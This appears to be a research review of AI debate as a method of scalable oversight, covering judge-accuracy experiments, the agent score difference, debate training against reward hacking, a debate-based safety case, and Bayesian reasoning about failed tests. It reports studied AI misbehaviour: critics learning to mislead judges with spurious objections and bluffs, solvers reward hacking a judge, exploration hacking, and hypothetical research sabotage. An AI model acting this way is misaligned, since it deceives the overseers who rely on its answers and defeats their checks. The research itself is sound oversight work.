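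Michael and colleagues introduced the assigned version of consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They intended it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound truthful to people who cannot check its answers. It also gives each answer an equal chance of being right, as debate does. These are good reasons to use it if the concern is a model that deceives its overseers. But as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for what debate would add in that setting, because nobody tells the model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

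### Judges who could not see the text

The early experiments used hard reading comprehension questions. Carro and colleagues summarise two 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, in which short debates did not make judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates between people, mostly from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story and could quote short passages from it, while the judge saw only the arguments and quotations. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of assigned consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

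The judges also stated probabilities. Their score for each debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. As with the Brier score, judges do best on average by stating what they really believe. They were paid by the hour whatever they scored, but competed on a leaderboard. Their calibration was fairly good overall, though they were overconfident when they felt most sure.

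With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing and deceiving, or that they had not found the right prompts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) soon tested this with similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive.

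| Judge | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate was ahead even in an early trial with an ordinary GPT-4 model and no selection of arguments, so the earlier failure may have had more to do with prompts than with skill. Skill also mattered. AI judges became more accurate as Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made consultants more persuasive.

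Human judges had lower Brier scores after debate than after consultancy, which Khan and colleagues took as a sign of better calibration. However, higher accuracy would have lowered the scores even without better calibration. A judge whose stated confidence always equalled their accuracy would score about 0.11 at 88 per cent accuracy and 0.17 at 78 per cent. Plots of confidence against accuracy are more direct evidence of calibration, and they show that people judging debates were somewhat underconfident.

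The AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was overconfident in every format. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, yet remained more than 98 per cent confident.

These experiments support debate as a way of getting hidden evidence to a judge. They give weaker support to the idea that debate helps a judge assess arguments, because the judges could rely on quotations that software had checked against the story. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate.

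### Judges who could see the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison included tasks in which the judge has all the relevant information but may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. According to Carro and colleagues' account of the comparison, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

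In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a mostly negative result in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. They tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The debaters chose their own positions, and the judge could decide that both were right or both were wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without any arguments, worked about as well as, or better than, either format.

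The worst failures came when both debaters were wrong. On the programming problems with two GPT-5-mini debaters, the judge was right in 11 per cent of these cases after debate and 62 per cent after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right. Debate changed 21 per cent of the verdicts the judge gave after seeing only the answers, and about three-quarters of the changes were for the worse.

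Three months later, they and a third researcher reported much better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The researchers measured macro-F1 and also reported how often the judge was wrong.

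| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge's errors, consultancy (%) | Judge's errors, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 30.3 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 19.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6 | 22.4 |

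The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the Qwen gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. In all three pairings, the improvement came with judges accepting fewer wrong answers, whereas in February they had accepted more.

One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed code ruled out only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge accepted the code when it saw no arguments. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum, and the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the total could not be less than 5, and rejected the code.

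### Did the change of metric produce the gains?

Elasky and colleagues preferred macro-F1 for a reason that did not depend on the February result. Consultancy makes judges more likely to agree with the proposer, and accuracy can hide this if most answers are right. A sceptic might still suspect that debate looked better only because the researchers changed the metric.

Accuracy also rose by 7 to 11 points in the three successful pairings, so the gains were not an artifact of macro-F1, although that metric made them look larger.

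Macro-F1 would probably have made part of the February result look worse. On the programming problems with two GPT-5-mini debaters, the judge accepted 39 per cent of wrong answers after consultancy and 90 per cent after debate. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all of those. If it goes from accepting 40 per cent of the wrong answers to accepting 90 per cent, accuracy falls from 92 to 82 per cent, but macro-F1 falls from 0.85 to 0.54.

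Something else must explain the change, and the two studies differed in several other ways.

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Code | BigCodeBench+ | CodeContests+ |
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Debaters and judges | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano; Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B | The five pairings above |
| Format | One or two proposed answers | One proposed answer |

Having two proposed answers seems to have hurt debate, but debate also trailed consultancy in most of the February comparisons with one proposed answer. The two-answer format therefore does not fully explain debate's weaker results.

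Elasky and colleagues blame errors in the programming dataset. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that produced ten, and the judge accepted it. The test marked the code and the judge's decision as wrong, although the debaters and judge had read the instructions correctly. When the team checked all 1,140 tasks in the original dataset, they found possible faults in 57 per cent.

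Faulty tests probably explain some of the wrong verdicts. The number is harder to estimate because the February experiments used a version that Elasky and Nakasako had already partly cleaned, whereas the later paper gives the version number of the original. Debate won only one of the eight February comparisons on the puzzles, and faulty tests cannot explain that result, because an answer to a puzzle counts as right only if it matches the target grid.

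The models' abilities better explain the rest. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic had almost no advantage. The judges also checked less when a critic was present. Among correct verdicts by the gpt-oss judge, for example, the share that involved real checking fell from 82 per cent after consultancy to 31 per cent after debate. Qwen3-4B, the judge in one of these pairings, had also been a judge in February, and debate had not helped it then either. With only five pairings, though, the researchers could not separate these conditions from the models' general ability.

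### How much of the gain came from the baseline?

Elasky and colleagues reran the Qwen3.5-122B debates with a simpler judge prompt, with a stronger judge, and with both. The table gives macro-F1.

| Judge and prompt | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
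| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

Debate scored about the same each time, while consultancy improved. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example, which led the smaller judge to reject too many correct answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges that part of the original gain came from a consultancy score that was too low, and treats 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. It does not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those larger gains might shrink too.

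The gain of 1.9 points is not statistically significant. Because that judge was as large as the debaters, the result provides little evidence about whether debate helps a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

The positive result also supports a simpler method than debate. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as judges who saw the full exchange, and their verdicts matched 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an independent critic can help a judge, but they provide no evidence that rebuttals help at the time of judging. Rebuttals could still matter if developers trained models on the outcomes.

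### People and AI models as judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a comparison of human and AI judges on claims about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in debates and, as the consultant, argued for an assigned answer. Each human judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again.

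| Human judges | Number of people | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | Confidence before (%) | Confidence after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 57.4 | 73.4 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started with more wrong answers to correct. Afterwards it was about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

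The changes of mind are more convincing evidence. After debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did, even though it misled them about as often as it corrected them.

Judges here rated their confidence from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a rating of 70 does not necessarily mean a 70 per cent chance of being right. Changes in confidence are easier to interpret than levels. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues report a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Human judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among judges who began with mainstream views and stayed wrong about a claim, confidence rose by 20.0 per cent after consultancy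 and 9.9 per cent after debate.

Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be chance, and was no better with consultancy. When the researchers first instructed models to adopt a true or false belief about the topic, debate significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The claim in the paper's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate is therefore too broad.

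The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also fit the reading comprehension results. Their experiment did not vary how much the judges knew, so it did not test that suggestion directly.

### When is calibration the better metric?

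Calibration matters if developers reward each debater with the probability the judge gives to its answer. Suppose a debate cannot settle a question, and the judge leans towards the wrong answer. If the judge gives that answer 0.55, the dishonest debater receives 0.55 and the honest one 0.45. If the judge gives it 0.95, they receive 0.95 and 0.05, which is a much stronger reward for the false answer. Both verdicts lower accuracy by the same amount. The objection to accuracy is therefore sound for this use, although a direct measure of the debaters' incentives, such as the agent score difference, may be even better than calibration.

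Confidence is also useful if people can set doubtful verdicts aside. When Khan and colleagues kept only human verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94 per cent. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the most confident human verdicts raised accuracy from 61 to 75 per cent but discarded almost three-quarters of the verdicts.

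If developers reduce each verdict to "accept" or "reject", they discard the probability, and good calibration no longer protects them from a wrong verdict. Calibration also cannot help when the judge is confident and wrong. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge invented a line of code that handled this case and rejected the warning. It reported 99 per cent confidence in its verdict, so an appeal to calibration would make this failure look worse.

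Anyone discounting the February result in this way would need to show that the judges were unsure when they accepted wrong answers. The good calibration of human judges in earlier experiments is not enough to show this, because one of the two answers in those experiments was always right. Those judges never had to consider that both debaters might be wrong, the case in which Elasky and Nakasako's judges did worst.

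## Should debate be scored by the incentives it gives the debaters?

Debate should be scored by the debaters' incentives if the question is whether training on it would make a model honest. The judge's accuracy can overstate or understate how well debate rewards honesty. But few of debate's bad results can be excused by switching to this metric, because in one common format it is nearly the same as the judge's score. Experiments that train the debaters are a better test. They suggest that debate can help a model learn to give right answers, although its critic may learn to mislead the judge.

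### Debate as a way to train models

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. Two copies of a model debate each other repeatedly, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour wins. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, so training should make both copies more honest. Irving and colleagues hoped this would hold at every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy.

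One of their examples shows how refutation could work when the judge knows much less than the debaters. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the prime numbers up to a million, and then has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debaters keep halving the disputed range until, after about 20 steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A debater who expects this does best by giving the right count at the start.

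In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither debater has to defend a falsehood. After training, developers can use the model's opening answer without holding a debate. The goal is for those answers to be honest, and the judge's verdicts matter because they determine the training rewards.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The debaters used a search algorithm to find strong moves, as a stand-in for training. With six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time, so honesty was the better strategy. That figure fell to 74.4 per cent when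 the liar did not have to name a digit in advance.

### What tests without training can miss

Many of the experiments on judges' accuracy and calibration used existing models and told them which answer to defend. They show how well a judge evaluates those models' arguments, but not which answers the models would learn to give if they were trained to win. An honest debater might lose because it has not learned to explain a flaw clearly, and training could fix that. The experiments could also make debate look more reliable than it would be with trained debaters, since a model with no practice at deceiving a judge may be easier to catch than one trained to do so.

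Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters, and they described their question as a "narrower prerequisite" of the claim about training. The question is still relevant to that claim, because a judge who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones cannot reward the right ones.

The idea of scoring debate by its incentives also predates most of the disappointing results. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. In their simplest model, debaters take turns revealing facts and score higher the closer their answer is to the judge's final belief. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, the best strategy is to give the true answer.

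That can fail with fewer turns. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three coins landed heads, and each debater can reveal one coin. Seeing two coins gives the judge no information about the answer, so the judge's belief stays at 50 per cent. The answer "50 per cent" then gets the highest reward, whatever the truth.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also states its safety argument in terms of incentives. If a problem has a debate protocol of the kind the paper defines, the debater arguing for the right answer always has the higher expected reward.

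### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into a metric for experiments, the agent score difference (ASD). For a question with one true and one false answer, it is

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that one instead. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to one. A positive ASD means the system scores better by telling the truth.

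The table shows how much ASD and accuracy can diverge. The first two rows are examples from Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, and the third row reverses the second.

| Judge | Who chooses the answer | p_true | p_false | Judge's accuracy | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | The AI system, usually truthful | 1 | 1 | About 90% | 0 |
| Finds the truth more convincing | Assigned at random | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.29 |
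| Finds the falsehood more convincing | Assigned at random | 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% | −0.29 |

The judge in the top row is accurate only because the system happens to be truthful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, chose to argue for the right answer on more than 90 per cent of a sample of maths problems. But this judge would reward a lie just as much, so training with it would give the model no reason to stay truthful.

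The other two judges always lean towards whatever they have just heard. They are right when the system argues for the truth and wrong when it argues for the falsehood, so both are 50 per cent accurate. But one rewards the system for honesty and the other rewards it for lying. Their accuracy scores don't reflect this difference, so the objection to accuracy is sound in cases like this.

An average ASD can also mislead. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to the truth and 0.6 to the falsehood on 90 questions, but 0.5 to the truth and 0.9 to the falsehood on 10 others. The average ASD is about 0.20, which looks like a reward for honesty, but a model that could recognise the 10 questions would do best by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases as well as the average.

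### When the incentive metric and the judge's score agree

In simultaneous debate, both debaters write their arguments for each round before seeing the other's. If they are identical copies of one model, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy a researcher decides to score. The two probabilities now come from one verdict and must add up to one, so

ASD = log [p_true / (1 − p_true)]

The ASD is positive exactly when the judge favours the right answer. If the judge assigns the right answer a probability of only 0.3, the ASD is log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and the lying debater scores higher.

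Defenders therefore cannot concede that judges did badly in this kind of debate and still say that the incentives were good. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates between two copies of the same model, Gemma-3-4B judged correctly 47.5 per cent of the time, so the debater with the false answer won slightly more than half of those debates.

ASD matters more for consultancy. If debate beats assigned consultancy on accuracy, that may be mostly because judges do better when they hear both sides than when they sometimes hear only the wrong one. ASD directly compares the rewards for lying and telling the truth, so we don't have to assume how often a consultant would lie.

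Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the metric on 100 school maths problems, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. The debaters and consultants were stronger models, some with a calculator that the judge did not have.

| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
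| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

These results use a version of ASD based on the Brier score, because logarithms can become infinite. The formula simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), so it ranges from −2 to 2.

Debate did best, but its advantage over the judge alone was small. In simultaneous debate, as when the judge answers alone, the two probabilities add up to one, so the scores can be converted back to probabilities. The judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.81 alone and 0.85 after a simultaneous debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger because consultancy did far worse than the judge alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate.

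They also found that ASD was higher in debates between more persuasive models, which is encouraging if developers plan to use debate with stronger systems. But the same was true when the judge read a single argument, so the trend is not specific to debate. It is also based on only five combinations of model and tools.

Another weakness is that the experiment relies on models to act dishonestly when prompted. If they are poor liars, p_false will be too low and ASD will make the protocol look safer than it is. A high ASD is therefore weaker evidence for a protocol than a low one is against it. The experiment also didn't train any models, so it measured the rewards that current models' arguments would earn, not what a model would learn from those rewards.

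### What a safety case would need

Good incentives are only part of an argument that a trained system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest. In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm in a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

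1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
2. Debaters using those strategies rarely give wrong answers.
3. The error rate stays low once the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm.

Judge accuracy and ASD are mainly evidence about claim 2. Claim 1 could fail even if honesty would earn the highest reward, because a model might deliberately avoid trying behaviour that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and do not yet know how to rule it out. For claim 4, they would run the agent in an offline data centre, reset it regularly and put its papers through repeated debates.

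Claim 2 also requires more than a careful judge. The prime-counting example works because the opponent can always tell which half of the range contains the error. In an "obfuscated argument", both debaters know a flaw exists but neither has the computing power to find it, so a dishonest debater can avoid losing. Buhl and colleagues hoped to prevent this with prover–estimator debate, in which one system breaks an answer into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities. This protocol also requires that small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested the protocol with reinforcement learning and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

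The type of mistake a judge makes also matters. The UK AISI, the government institute behind the work, explains in its posted version of the safety case that random errors should even out during training but systematic ones will not. Suppose one judge picks the wrong answer at random in 20 per cent of debates. The right answer still wins 80 per cent of the time on every question, so honesty is always the better strategy. Another judge is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but always on the same kind of question. Training with this judge would teach the model to give false answers to those questions, even though the judge is more accurate overall.

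Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety along these lines. One gap they identified was a lack of experiments on whether debate training works in practice.

### What happened when researchers trained debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to give better-calibrated probabilities. During the debaters' training, their win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate.

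The debaters also learned to use more evidence. Their speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words after training, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. This supports the idea that an opponent discourages empty persuasion.

But Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer, so the model could not learn to choose the true one. They also found little sign that refutation helped. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent after reading what two consultants had written without seeing each other's arguments. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on debaters refuting lies, so this result gives it little support.

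In 2026, two groups ran a closer test, in which one copy of a model solved maths problems and another criticised its solutions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment and describes the other, by Wells and colleagues. In the Wells experiment, the solver's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade a weaker AI judge with spurious objections.

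These two results are compatible because the solver can have a good incentive even when the judge is unreliable. Suppose the critic influences a judge to accept only 30 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, the judge is correct on only 42. Yet a right answer is three times as likely to win as a wrong one, an incentive that judge accuracy alone doesn't measure, so the solver should still learn to give right answers.

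Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems, which led the researchers to limit how much it could reason before answering. So some of the gain may have come from learning to work within that limit.

### Debate training and reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a stronger model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and soon fell behind the solver. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. In the baseline, the solver trained with the same judge but without a critic.

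The researchers wanted to know whether debate would reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in its rewards instead of getting better at the task. They knew the right answers but kept them out of the training, and used them only to check the solver and the judge. To score the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)]

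where a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepted, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. The solver was learning to get high scores from the judge by means other than correct maths. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

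| Source of reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6 |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Right answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the right answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that the accuracy lasts. Without known answers, a developer would not know when to stop training, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy is safer than one that soon declines.

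It is less clear how much of the stability came from the critic's arguments. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning alone might have delayed the reward hacking, so a baseline trained at the same rate would be a useful comparison.

It is also not certain that the critic has to train. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that solver and critic must learn together. They also mention a study by Gould and colleagues, who approximated training by generating several responses and selecting among them, and found that a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little.

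### What the critic learned

The solver's incentives in this experiment were better than the critic's. The critic earned nothing by agreeing with a correct solution, and it did best if the judge rejected every solution, right or wrong. Some prompts told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct answers. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, by contrast, both debaters could defend the same answer.

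In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge tended to favour long responses. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. But a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

The problem got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and keeping its responses short. The critic then often bluffed successfully. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had become with the normal judge and no reply. This is better evidence that rebuttal helps than Arnesen and colleagues found, although the replies also became more manipulative.

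Kenton and colleagues then tested how easy it is to defend the truth. Critics trained with known answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A critic rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. Either way, being able to identify a false answer was not enough to convince this judge that it was false.

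Another test used a prompt telling the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, which suggests that right answers were the easier way to win. But this also happened without a critic, so it is not specific to debate. A prompt is also a mild form of misalignment, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

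### Does the incentive metric protect debate from failure?

Defenders of debate could use the incentive metric to protect it from negative results if they dismissed every test without training and never ran one with training. This was easier when there were few tests with training. Researchers can now train a solver and check whether its answers improve, and debate could fail that check.

Scoring debate by incentives does not reverse its earlier failures either. In a negative result that Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026, one judge accepted 39 per cent of wrong answers after consultancy and 90 per cent after debate. If the judge accepted every right answer in both cases, switching from a wrong answer to a right one would raise a model's chance of acceptance by 61 percentage points under consultancy and only 10 under debate. On these assumptions, debate gives a much weaker incentive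 for honesty, so the result would still be negative under the new metric.

Examining incentives also reveals problems that measuring only the solver's accuracy can miss. Kenton and colleagues' critic had an incentive to attack correct solutions even as the solver improved. That may be acceptable if developers discard the critic and use only the solver's answers. In this experiment, though, the same model played both roles, and the researchers did not test whether learning to mislead a judge as the critic made it less honest elsewhere.

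The evidence is still limited to questions with known answers. Researchers need those answers to calculate ASD or to check a trained solver, but debate is meant for questions that people cannot easily check. Kenton and colleagues caution that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions than in maths.

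## How much should a failure on a disputed metric change one's mind?

Failing a test should lower confidence in a method if methods that achieve their goal are less likely to fail it than methods that don't. The bigger the difference, the more a failure should count. A defender who says that even a good method would probably have failed can reasonably discount the result, but will usually have to discount past successes on the same metric too.

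### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Let G be the claim that a method achieves its goal, and let F be the observation that it failed a test. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, apply the rule to failed experiments in this form:

P(G | F) / P(not G | F) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(F | G) / P(F | not G)]

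The left side is the odds that the method is good, given that it failed. The first bracket is the odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, the chance that a good method fails divided by the chance that a bad one fails. Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50 per cent, and odds of 3 mean 75 per cent.

The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative. Suppose a researcher starts 50 per cent confident that a method is good, and thinks a good method would fail the test 30 per cent of the time and a bad one 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so a failure lowers the researcher's confidence to 25 per cent. The ratio for a pass is 0.7/0.1, or 7, so a pass raises confidence to 87.5 per cent.

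A defender then objects that the metric is a poor guide, and that even a good method would fail it 80 per cent of the time. If that is right, the ratio for a failure is 0.8/0.9 and confidence in the method falls only to 47 per cent, so most of the evidence against the method is gone. But the ratio for a pass is now 0.2/0.1, or 2, so a pass would raise confidence only to 67 per cent.

### Discounting failures means discounting successes

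The two effects go together because of conservation of expected evidence. The probability someone holds before a test must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. On the researcher's original figures, the method has a 60 per cent chance of failing, so the average is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 87.5 = 50 per cent. On the defender's figures, it has an 85 per cent chance of failing, and the average is again 50 per cent.

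Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, derive the principle from the basic laws of probability. In one of their examples, an analyst is 84 per cent confident in a hypothesis and is about to make another observation. The result has an 80 per cent chance of raising this figure by about 6 points and a 20 per cent chance of lowering it by about 24, so the expected change is zero.

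Someone who calls judge accuracy the wrong metric after a bad result for debate should also give less weight to Khan and colleagues' finding that debate made human judges more accurate. Likewise, someone who dismisses probing as a test of sparse autoencoders should be less impressed when a new design does well on probing tests.

However, the discounts need not be equal. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction can balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. The table shows four illustrative tests, each starting from 50 per cent confidence.

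| Test | Good methods that fail (%) | Bad methods that fail (%) | Confidence after a failure (%) | Confidence after a pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's view | 30 | 90 | 25 | 87.5 |
| Defender's view | 80 | 90 | 47 | 67 |
| Very hard test | 80 | 99 | 45 | 95 |
| Easy test | 5 | 50 | 9 | 66 |

A defender can, without contradiction, give little weight to a failure on a very hard test and a lot of weight to a pass, but only with a reason to think that bad methods almost never pass. That is difficult to argue for single-latent probing, because even Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders with random encoders did clearly better than guessing.

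If good reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for a good autoencoder, critics can dismiss good reconstruction scores and still take bad ones seriously without contradicting themselves.

### Which assumption should take the blame?

So far, the defender has only asserted that a good method would often fail. The usual reason is that the test relied on an extra assumption, which might be false. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists always test a group of hypotheses together. When a prediction fails, he wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman 2018, *How to never be wrong*). The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

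For a probing test of sparse autoencoders, the two hypotheses might be:

- A: the method finds the right features.
- B: the right features help on this task.

Suppose a researcher gives A a probability of 60 per cent and B 50 per cent, and treats them as independent. A method passes the test 80 per cent of the time if both are true and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. The table gives the probability of each combination of A and B, and the probability that the combination holds and the method fails.

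| Combination | Probability before the test (%) | Chance of failing (%) | Probability of this combination and a failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| Only A true | 30 | 90 | 27 |
| Only B true | 20 | 90 | 18 |
| Neither true | 20 | 90 | 18 |

The last column adds up to 69 points. A is true in 33 of them and B in 24, so a failure lowers the probability of A to about 48 per cent and that of B to about 35 per cent.

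If the researcher had given B only a 20 per cent chance, the same failure would have lowered the probability of A from 60 to about 56 per cent. Even a method that finds the right features would then fail 76 per cent of the time, so a failure would be only weak evidence against A. A pass would also be weaker evidence, raising the probability of A to 78 per cent instead of 87.

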